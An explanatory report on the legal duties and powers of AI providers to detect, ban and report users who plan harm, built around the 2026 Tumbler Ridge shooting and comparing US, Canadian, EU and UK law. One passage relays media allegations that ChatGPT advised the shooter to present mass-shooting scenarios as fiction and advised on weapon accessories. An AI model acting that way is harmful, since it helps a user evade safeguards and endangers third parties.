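# Duties and Powers of AI Providers in Policing Their Users

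## What are AI providers asked to do about harmful users, and what powers does that take?

AI providers are companies that run an AI system, such as a chatbot, and give people or businesses access to it. Nearly all of their users are harmless, but a few use the system to plan violence, run frauds or prepare other crimes. Governments and victims' families increasingly expect providers to notice these users and stop them. This can mean reading private conversations, closing accounts and passing information to the police. Providers need the technical means to take these steps, and depending on the country, the law may require a step, allow it, forbid it or leave it unregulated.

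Much of the current debate stems from a mass shooting in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Staff then reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the company's usage rules and whether to report her. OpenAI shut down the account but did not report her. O'Leary (2026), a letter from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, confirms these events and explains that the company made no report because it had not seen "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold for going to the police.

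On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school, CP24 (2026) reported, before killing herself. OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, two days after the attack, according to Mother Jones (2026). The public learned of the earlier ban later that month. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The company confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the letter was authentic.

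OpenAI admitted that Van Rootselaar also had a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary wrote that the company runs a system to catch banned users who return, that the system missed her, and that staff found the other account only after her name became public. Nobody outside the investigation and the company can say with confidence what she did with the account or why the system missed it. Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* that victims' families, who are suing OpenAI in California, allege there was no safeguard to get around. They say OpenAI's customer service told people with deactivated accounts to wait 30 days and sign up again, or to sign up at once with a different email address.

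That allegation can be partly checked. An OpenAI help page did contain this advice, but it was addressed to people who had deleted their own accounts, though it also mentioned deactivated accounts in passing. A later version, OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion*, says that deactivated accounts follow a different process. The public page therefore partly supports the claim but doesn't prove it. Better evidence would be the email that OpenAI allegedly sends to users whose accounts it has shut down. The families' lawyers described that email in a press release covered by Tumbler RidgeLines' *Families of shooting victims file suit*.

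About a dozen OpenAI employees debated the case and some urged leaders to alert Canadian police, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had considered alerting the police. In complaints that Bond (2026) describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, survivors allege that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat against real people and recommended a report, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that department took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role. His denial concerns who decided and why, and does not settle whether some investigators recommended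 a report. The Journal's account is the best available on that question, though its sources are anonymous.

The conversations would settle more, but most of them are not public. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reported that British Columbia's attorney general complained that the company would not give them to the province. Mother Jones published what it says are extracts in September 2026, but The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, relayed a further media allegation from November that the chatbot had advised on weapon accessories. Until the logs come out in court or at an inquiry, outsiders can't really judge whether "not credible and imminent"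 was a reasonable reading in June 2025.

It is also unclear whether a report would have prevented the attack. British Columbia, which has sued OpenAI, asserts that a single phone call could have done so (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). But local police already knew Van Rootselaar, having visited her home several times over mental-health concerns. They had once removed guns that were later returned, but the attack involved other guns. A report from OpenAI would have given police more information, but how they would have acted on it is unknown.

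### The five steps of enforcement

Enforcement against a harmful user has up to five steps: detection, human review, suspension (removing the user's access temporarily or permanently), referral (reporting the user to the police or another authority without being asked) and warning other companies. In a June 2025 case, OpenAI carried out the first three steps and considered a referral. Published accounts mention no warning to other AI companies.

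Detecting harmful users requires access to what people write, at a scale that only software can handle. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless), reasoning models and tools that match files against known illegal material. A message may look innocent on its own but not as part of a long conversation, so the software must process the conversation history as well as the latest message. ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Mother Jones. At that volume, a detector that wrongly flagged one query in a million would raise more than 2,500 false alarms a day.

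People review those alarms, or at least the most serious ones, to tell real plans from invented ones. In *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, says the usual false positives (harmless users wrongly marked as dangerous) are novelists, fantasists, and researchers who invent threats to see how the chatbot reacts. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, says in the same report that before calling a threat urgent, a reviewer should find out things such as where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere, and whether they have the means to carry it out.

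A chat log contains very little of the information needed to assess a threat. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had the conversations, police had the history of guns and home visits, and Roblox, a gaming platform, hosted a game Van Rootselaar had made that simulated a mass shooting. Professional threat assessors combine such information, but an AI company reviewing one account mostly can't. It can employ reviewers with the training to recognise a serious case and the authority to pass it on quickly.

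To suspend an account, a provider only needs to know which account broke the rules and be able to turn it off. Keeping the person out also requires recognising them under another email address, which OpenAI failed to do. Mother Jones quotes a threat assessor with decades of experience who has seen many subjects "work around an account ban and keep going". A ban also means the provider can no longer monitor the user. A Canadian law-enforcement source told the magazine that OpenAI's ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by letting the person "go use some alternative chatbot".

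To refer a user to the police, a provider needs a name or some other lead to a real person, a rough location, and enough evidence for an officer to act on. It also needs a police contact and a threshold for making referrals. At the ministers' request, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, which suggests the existing channel was inadequate. In setting its threshold, which it has since loosened, OpenAI weighed the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit causes a family. That distress is a real harm, though the argument may sound self-serving after a massacre. Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often mishandled the reports they did receive.

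Warning other AI companies would address the user who moves to a rival chatbot. The provider would need an identifier that the recipient can match (an email address is a poor one, as the second account showed), a channel for sending it, and the freedom to share it. OpenAI's description of its enforcement covers detection, review, bans, reports to the police and notices to the parents of teenage users, but does not mention other AI companies.

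### What a provider knows about its users

A message to a chatbot has no human recipient, whereas a post on a social network usually has readers, who can report it if it frightens them. This undermines the common comparison between chatbots and social networks, which have dealt with threats for years. Osman (2026), in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, likens messaging a chatbot to writing in a diary or confiding in a friend. The best reason for asking providers to act is that often no one else could notice a threat. But they can notice one only by reading something close to a diary, and that intrusion is the best argument for limiting their powers.

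The provider also has a stake in what a chat reveals, because its own product wrote half of the conversation. Marple argued in the New York Times report that companies hesitate to volunteer chats to the police partly because the chats may show the chatbot making things worse. A social network that reports a threatening post has less to fear, since it did not write the reply.

AI providers are also often compared to banks, which must report customers they suspect of crime. But a bank must verify its customers' identities before it opens an account, whereas OpenAI requires only "some users" to verify their identity or age. For many of the rest, the company may have little more than an email address and whatever they type about themselves.

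Providers often know even less about people who use their models through a business than about those with consumer accounts. Companies buy "enterprise" plans on terms that, with rare exceptions, keep the provider from seeing staff conversations. According to Mother Jones, these plans covered more than 9 million ChatGPT users in spring 2026. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor them for safety, but an AI industry source told the magazine that the area is often "a total blind spot". A threat assessor described about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of which concerned possible violence in corporate workplaces. The chatbot use came to light only because investigations were already under way.

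A business can also build its own product on a provider's model, with its software sending customers' requests to the model. The provider then doesn't know who is typing. It may see the text of a request, but the only account it can close belongs to the business, which may also serve thousands of harmless customers.

### Duties, permissions, powers and safe harbours

A duty is an act the law requires, with a sanction for not doing it. American law, for instance, requires providers to report child sexual exploitation material they find on their services. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026.

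American law generally bars technology companies from revealing users' private conversations without a judge's order, but makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious physical injury. Revealing a conversation under this exception is called an emergency disclosure. It is a permission, meaning an act that the law allows but does not require, and the exception itself carries no penalty for staying silent.

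Here, a provider has the power to act against a user only if it is both legally permitted and practically able to do so. OpenAI has the power to close an account because its terms allow this and it controls the login. It was also legally free to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT permanently, but it lacked the power because it was not able to do so.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability for an act done under stated conditions. For example, one protects an American bank that reports a suspicious transfer to the authorities from a lawsuit by the customer it reported.

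With these terms the trouble is easier to state. Demands on providers can outrun their powers. After the shooting British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national minimum threshold at which every AI company must report a user. Suppose Canada adopted one. A provider could meet it only where it can see the conversation, can work out who and where the user is, and may lawfully pass the information on. It would also want protection for the day when the dangerous user turns out to be a novelist. For someone typing into a business customer's app, it might have none of these. (Tumbler Ridge is a weaker example of this than it first appears. OpenAI weighed a referral and decided against it, so a lack of means was probably not what stopped it. The gap between demand and ability shows much more plainly in the failed ban.)

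Providers can also exercise powers before there are rules to check them. OpenAI read and assessed Van Rootselaar's conversations and decided how to respond under its own criteria. Osman found in March 2026 that Canada still left such decisions to the companies. Taylor Owen, a McGill University researcher who advises the Canadian government on online safety, told her that this monitoring happens even without regulation: "We just don't know how and by whom and under what terms".

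Users penalized by mistake have little recourse. OpenAI lets them appeal, but it hears the appeals itself. In *Account Deactivated*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, a customer describes losing an account in July 2026 and then losing the appeal, both without a clear explanation. Nobody has verified the story, and a single complaint doesn't show how common such errors are. Hardly anyone outside the company can find out. O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" in February 2026. OpenAI's published figures for the following months include the child-safety reports and 28 emergency requests from governments, but not the number of users it referred to the police for planning violence.

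## Which laws require AI providers to act against their users?

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States or Canada clearly requires an AI provider to tell the police that a user is planning a shooting. American law does require providers to report child sexual abuse material. The European Union imposes a wider duty that covers threats to anyone's life, but it may not apply to chatbots. Canada's government has proposed a law, but it would not require providers to report users to the police. Plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge attack are asking an American court to find that ordinary negligence law already imposes such a duty.

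### Child sexual abuse material

The clearest duty is in section 2258A of Title 18 of the United States Code. It applies once a provider has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence involving child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking or the online enticement of a child. The provider must report the apparent offence as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that makes the reports available to police. It must also keep the reported material for a year. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that, with lower maximums for providers that have fewer than 100 million monthly users.

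Under the statute, providers "shall" report apparent abuse-material offences, but "may" report facts that suggest only that someone is planning one. People who want providers to report planned shootings are therefore asking for more than American law requires even for planned abuse-material offences.

The statute expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for material. A company that never searches will have little to report, so the number of reports OpenAI files depends heavily on its decision to search. A provider also doesn't have to find out who the user is, and it chooses which of the identifying details it already holds to include in a report.

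Section 2258B protects providers from civil claims and criminal charges over the reports they make and the material they keep, unless they act with malice, recklessness or intentional misconduct. Parents will therefore struggle to sue a provider that reports a family photograph by honest mistake.

The law limits how AI companies can detect images of child abuse. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that companies can compare files with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. But they generally may not view such material or train a detector on it, and they may not generate it to test their own safeguards. Hashes of known images don't identify newly generated ones. NCMEC received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child exploitation in the first half of 2025.

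Kale and colleagues read the duty as covering AI developers and providers, and the companies act as if it does, but it may not cover chatbots. The statute applies to "electronic communication services" and "remote computing services", the same categories that set the reach of the Stored Communications Act, the American law on private messages held by technology companies. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding whether to unseal documents, and her finding is not a ruling that the Act doesn't apply. But if a later court held that ChatGPT belongs to neither category, section 2258A would presumably not cover it either. Congress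 could fix that odd result with a short amendment.

### Negligence and the therapist's duty to protect

Courts can also find a duty without a new statute. Negligence law makes people pay for harm their carelessness causes if they owed the victim a duty of care. American courts generally hold that people have no duty to protect strangers from a third person's violence. They make exceptions where the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or with the dangerous person, and the best-known exception concerns therapists.

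It comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision of the California Supreme Court. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors alerted the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who concludes, or ought to conclude, that a patient is seriously likely to attack someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, provided the therapist can reasonably work out who it is. (The case is awkward for anyone who thinks a call to the police is enough, since the doctors made one.)

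California wrote therapists' duty to protect people threatened by their patients into statute in 1985. A therapist there can now meet the duty, and so avoid liability, by making reasonable efforts to notify both the police and the threatened person. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit therapists to disclose a threat, and four that do neither.

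Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes adapting the rule to AI companies, but only for conversations that a company's own automated systems have flagged as potentially dangerous. The company might then have to restrict the user's access or, in extreme cases, alert the authorities or an emergency contact. She would consider including users who endanger themselves. Her example is *Gavalas v. Google*, a suit by a father whose son killed himself after what the complaint describes as a romantic relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted or suspended it.

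Lior thinks the rule suits AI companies better than therapists in one respect. A therapist must break a strong duty of confidentiality to give a warning, while AI companies owe their users a much weaker one. This difference matters less than it seems to, because a conversation is no less private to the user when the law protects it weakly, and legislators who worry about chatbot privacy may well strengthen the protection.

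Lior acknowledges several difficulties. Even trained therapists predict violence poorly, and content moderators have less training. The doctors knew Tarasoff's name, but many violent chats don't include a name. AI companies also have millions of users, far more than a therapist has patients, so a broad duty could encourage mass surveillance. If only companies that know about a threat can be liable, the duty could also encourage them to stop looking. Lior expects courts to reject deliberately avoiding knowledge of threats as a way to escape liability, but no court has yet had to decide this for a chatbot.

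The most important objection in court is that a provider has no clinical relationship with its users. A therapist examines and treats a patient, and can sometimes start the process of confining one. An AI company's reviewer may read a few flagged chats by someone they have never spoken to. The chatbot talks with the user at length, but it is a product with no professional duties. The two-step test in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, a 2021 California Supreme Court decision, requires a plaintiff to first establish a special relationship or some other recognised basis for a duty to protect. If the plaintiff does, judges then consider whether policy reasons should limit the duty. The Tumbler Ridge families therefore can't win this claim just by showing that a phone call would have been easy and sensible.

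### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Families filed seven suits in the federal court in northern California in April 2026, and thirty more suits followed on September 2. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI on September 21. Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026), in *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge*, compared the province's complaint with an earlier one by the family of the teacher's aide and found that both make the same eight claims in the same order. The family's complaint also makes three others, including wrongful death.

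The province's main claim, which relies on *Tarasoff*, is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. Other claims would not require a therapist's duty. The province alleges negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to a person known to be unfit to have it, because Van Rootselaar regained access to ChatGPT after the ban. It also alleges that ChatGPT was defectively designed because it validated users and did not reliably refuse them, and that OpenAI aided and abetted the attack. The aiding and abetting claim requires proof of actual knowledge and intent, and seems much the hardest to establish.

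British Columbia wants to recover public money, including the cost of policing, health care, demolishing the school and building a new one, but it has not named a sum. Parminder Kumar Sharma points out that the province had passed special statutes allowing it to recover such costs when it sued tobacco and opioid companies, and that it has no equivalent statute for this case.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada. In a motion reported by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, it said that the shooting involves British Columbia's police, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools, and that the province's courts are "best suited" to judge them. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) adds the argument that a California court cannot compel many of the witnesses to testify. The families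 reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They also fear that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules would leave some of them with little compensation. The choice of court could affect the duty itself, since *Tarasoff* does not bind a Canadian judge.

*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that in November the company turned to substantive arguments and asked the court to dismiss all 41 cases. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had argued that ChatGPT acted as something like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That rules out the statute on therapists, but it doesn't fully answer Stacey's comparison, because the judges in *Tarasoff* based the original rule on the relationship between therapist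 and patient, and judges could in principle recognise another such relationship.

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. This argument fits the claims about what ChatGPT told the shooter better than it fits the failure-to-warn claim, which concerns what OpenAI's staff did with the information they had. It is harder to see how protecting the chatbot's words would excuse the staff's silence.

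The plaintiffs' strongest allegation is that two reviewers recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If proved, it would greatly weaken the objection that companies can't predict violence, since these reviewers would have predicted it. It would not show whom she threatened, though the conversations may help establish that. Judge Corley ordered OpenAI's chat records released on December 8, with narrow redactions, and kept conversations about making weapons and explosives sealed for now. By December 5, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI owed a duty to warn.

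Florida sued OpenAI on a different theory in June 2026, alleging that the company failed to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous. Bond describes the suit as the first by a state against OpenAI. If Florida won, a provider would have to be candid about its product, but it would not have to act against anyone using it.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026, four months after the shooting. The bill would regulate chatbots as well as social media, and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. Its introduction counted as first reading. According to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from two days later, the bill still had to pass two more readings in the House of Commons and three in the Senate, and the regulations that would follow had not been drafted.

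Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The provider must have measures that make the chatbot "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user" and direct the user to a suitable crisis service. The service must be available at that moment and let the user speak to a human.

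Geist's *Everything All At Once* calls this the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge. It is limited, because the provider would not have to close the account or tell anyone else, and the user could ignore the referral. The trigger is also an expressed intention, which a user can disguise. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to present mass-shooting scenarios as fictional. Section 51 seems better designed for a person in despair who might accept help than for one hiding a plan.

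The bill would not require providers to notify police of a risk of death or serious injury, but each would have to publish a digital safety plan describing "the criteria and processes, if any," that it uses to decide when to do so. Because of the words "if any," a provider with no criteria could comply by saying so. Each provider would also have to publish how many notifications it made, a figure missing from OpenAI's current reports, and in what circumstances. A review after five years would recommend whether to make notification compulsory. Geist, a Canadian law professor who opposes compulsory reporting on privacy grounds, supports requiring disclosure first and considering compulsory notification later.

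The bill's reach is uncertain. It would cover chatbots "capable" of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, and Geist argues that these include general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The definition quoted by the technology lawyer Barry Sookman also requires a website or app that the Canadian public can access. A chatbot that a company provides only to its own staff would therefore probably not be covered, even though some of the worrying cases arise at work. Regulations would set a minimum number of users and could exempt systems built for particular purposes.

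A provider that broke the rules could face an administrative penalty of up to 3% of its global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater. For offences, the maximum would rise to 5% or $20 million. According to Sookman, the bill would not give victims a general right to sue.

The British Columbia government has asked Ottawa for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for serious safety concerns and credible risks. In September, its attorney general also asked for a Criminal Code change to make people accountable for what AI does, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported. Only the reporting thresholds would govern when a company should call the police about a user, since the Criminal Code change concerns who is accountable for the chatbot's own conduct.

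### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to the rule British Columbia wants. It applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. A service that learns of anything raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens a person's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. The duty covers both past crimes and those likely to happen. A service that can't tell which country is concerned can inform Europol, the EU's police agency. The maximum fine is 6% of annual worldwide turnover.

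A "suspicion" that a crime is "likely" is a lower bar than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI looked for in June 2025. If Van Rootselaar had lived in France, OpenAI might have had to report her conversations even if it was right that they did not meet its own test. A provider would not have to report fraud that endangers nobody's safety.

All this depends on whether a chatbot is a hosting service, and the Act does not mention chatbots. It defines hosting as storing information provided by a user at that user's request. ChatGPT seems to fit, because it stores the files users upload and keeps their conversations so that they can return to them. But people mainly use a chatbot to get answers, so a court could treat the storage as incidental. The chatbot's replies also fit the definition poorly, because the user did not provide them. This matters less for Article 18, since the user's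 own messages are usually what reveal a threat. The argument for coverage is therefore reasonably good for a consumer chatbot with saved histories, but weaker where a business runs its own app on a provider's model and keeps the conversations itself.

Article 18 does not require providers to search for activity to report. The Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, and it lets companies that search voluntarily and in good faith keep their protection from liability for what users store. The reporting duty also gives providers a lawful ground for passing on personal data. Unlike the American rule on child abuse material, Article 18 contains no express immunity for mistaken reports.

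The EU's AI Act requires some AI companies to manage the dangers of their models, but it does not require them to report particular users to the police. *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (Fiorinelli and Zucca, 2025) concluded that neither the Act nor European cybercrime law directly addresses the criminal misuse of generative AI. Under the Act, companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company could monitor for people seeking help with biological weapons or cyberattacks to reduce those risks.

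Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services and services where users can encounter each other's content. A simple chatbot can fall outside the Act because a private conversation with it involves only one user. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained that the Act may cover a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share material with each other. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content.

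The UK's Online Safety Act requires a service that connects users to take proportionate steps, beyond removing posts, to reduce the risk that people use it to commit or assist listed crimes, including fraud and threats to kill. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act also provides for reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency, but it imposes no general duty to report users who plan violence.

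### American chatbot laws and companies' promises

Several American states have begun to regulate chatbots, mostly to protect the person using them. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "companion" chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Sookman sees these laws as a model for Canada's Bill C-34, but the bill also covers an intention to hurt someone else.

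California also has a reporting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Passed in 2025, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. But the law is about disasters. It defines a "catastrophic" risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so one person's plan to attack a school would not normally meet the definition.

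The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in Congress in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to check users' ages and keep children away from AI companions. The age checks would give companies more information about who their users are, but the bill as introduced did not require them to report violent users.

Much therefore depends on the companies' own promises. No statute compelled OpenAI to make the promises in its February 2026 letter to the Canadian government, but breaking them could have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices. One of British Columbia's claims is "negligent undertaking", the theory that a company that takes on a protective task can be liable for doing it carelessly. The province says OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats. It may have to prove that the authorities or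 the public relied on this, a point Parminder Kumar Sharma lists as untested. If the theory succeeds, voluntary commitments will be partly enforceable, and lawyers will have a reason to advise companies to promise less.

### The duties side by side

| Source and status | Trigger | Act required | Sanction | Power or safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 2258A, in force | Actual knowledge of an apparent child sexual exploitation offence | Report to NCMEC and keep the material for a year | Fine of up to $850,000, then $1 million, for the largest providers | Broad immunity for reporting; no duty to monitor |
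| US negligence law, untested for AI providers | Under *Tarasoff*, serious danger to an identifiable person | Reasonable care, possibly including a warning | Damages | No specific safe harbour for AI providers |
| Canada's Bill C-34, section 51, first reading in June 2026 | User expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to cause serious harm | Interrupt the chat and direct the user to a crisis service | Up to 5% of global revenue or $20 million for offences | No new power to report to police |
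| Canada's Bill C-34, safety plan, same stage | Operating a regulated chatbot | Publish any police-notification criteria and the number of notifications | As above | Provider sets its own criteria; review after five years |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18, in force but unsettled for chatbots | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Promptly inform the authorities | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Lawful ground to share data; no express immunity for mistaken reports |
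| EU AI Act, duties on the most powerful models | Systemic risk or a serious incident | Reduce the risk and report incidents to the AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | No specific power to report users |
| UK Online Safety Act, in force but with limited reach over chatbots | Risk of illegal content or listed crimes on a covered service | Proportionate steps to reduce the risk | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million | No general duty to report planned violence |
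| California and New York companion-chatbot laws, in force | User expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer the user to a crisis service | Private suits in California; up to $15,000 a day in New York | No duty to report threats to others |
| California's frontier AI law, in force | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk to life | Alert an authority within 24 hours | Up to $1 million per violation | Covers disasters, not ordinary violent users |
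| Companies' promises, voluntary | Whatever the company has set | Whatever the company has promised | Possible deception or negligent-undertaking claims | None |

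## When may a provider suspend an account, and what does it owe the user?

A provider can close an account under the contract each user accepts when signing up, without needing a statute. Providers draft these contracts to leave themselves wide discretion, but other law sets some limits. A banned user in the European Union may have a right to reasons and an appeal, depending on how the law classifies the service, while a banned user in the United States gets little more than the provider chooses to offer.

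### The power in the contract

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes enforcement almost entirely with the word "may". OpenAI may warn a user, stop them from sharing content, or limit or end their access. It may then notify them "with details and reasons", and if they appeal, it "may reassess". OpenAI firmly commits only to reversing the action if the appeal succeeds, which gives users little protection without a published standard for deciding appeals.

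Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has similar freedom. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, found that Anthropic's usage policy for its API (the connection through which a customer's own software sends requests to a model) does not guarantee users a warning, time to fix the problem or an appeal. In practice Anthropic sends warnings and offers an appeal form, but it could probably stop doing both without breaching the contract.

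A ban is weak evidence that a user is dangerous. Anthropic's stated grounds for a ban include repeated breaches of its usage policy, but also opening an account from a country it does not serve. OpenAI closes some accounts because the holder missed a deadline for proving their age (OpenAI, *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time*).

American courts have usually dismissed lawsuits by people banned from social networks, often under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from many claims over the content they choose to carry. Section 230 less clearly covers the closing of a chatbot account, because the user was not publishing anything. A paying customer may still have a contract claim over the unused part of a subscription, though few people would hire a lawyer over such a small sum.

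### Consumer, discrimination and data-protection law

The EU's directive on unfair contract terms restricts what a provider can put in its contracts with consumers, though not with businesses. A term that a consumer had no chance to negotiate does not bind them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes one that lets a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless it has serious grounds, and one that lets it keep money for services it has not yet supplied. Evidence that someone was planning an attack would surely count as serious grounds. The directive is more useful to a subscriber who lost an account over something minor, though it is more likely to get them a refund than their account back.

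Discrimination law limits the reasons a provider may ban a user. In October 2026, holders of Russian passports complained that Anthropic had suspended them after they completed its identity checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a paying subscriber in New Zealand, a country Anthropic serves, who lost access immediately after submitting a Russian passport. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. Anthropic's published rules do not exclude Russian citizens, and nobody has established that nationality caused the suspensions.

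If a provider treated users differently because of their nationality, the legality would depend on where the user lives. New Zealand's Human Rights Act prohibits discrimination based on nationality or citizenship, while the EU's racial equality directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. Discrimination law can also apply to a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others, such as a detector that misreads one language more often than another. To prove that, a user would need error rates by language, which only the provider could produce.

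Data-protection law limits a provider's use of automated decisions to suspend accounts. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but a company that relies on that exception must still let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, finding that human involvement was little more than symbolic.

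Uber's drivers lost their income. A freelance programmer who used a chatbot for work all day might be able to show a comparable effect, but someone who used it for recipes would struggle to. A provider can also avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision. A user in Georgia shared an unauthenticated message, apparently from Anthropic, according to which automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" of a policy violation and staff had reviewed them. After the Uber ruling, a European court would want to know how long the reviewer looked and whether they could have decided otherwise.

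### European rules on reasons and complaints

When a hosting service closes an account over content the user provided, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" no later than the day the closure takes effect. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the required contents, which include the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the contract term at issue, an explanation of how the content broke it, and the ways to challenge the decision. The message quoted above would fall well short because it cites "signals" that "violate our Usage Policy" without identifying a rule or anything the user did.

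Even if a chatbot with saved conversations is a hosting service, which is likely but unsettled, Article 17 doesn't cover every suspension. It applies only when the provider acts because it considers information from the user illegal or contrary to its terms, so it probably doesn't cover a ban for living in an unsupported country or failing an identity check. It also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so it doesn't require a provider to explain a ban for posting such content.

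Article 20 gives users the right to complain through a free electronic system, which the company must keep available for at least six months after the decision. According to the text that Prighter reproduces, suitably qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the company may not rely on automated tools alone to decide it. But the article covers only online platforms, meaning hosting services that spread users' information to the public. That includes a gallery of chatbots that users have built for each other, but not a private chat.

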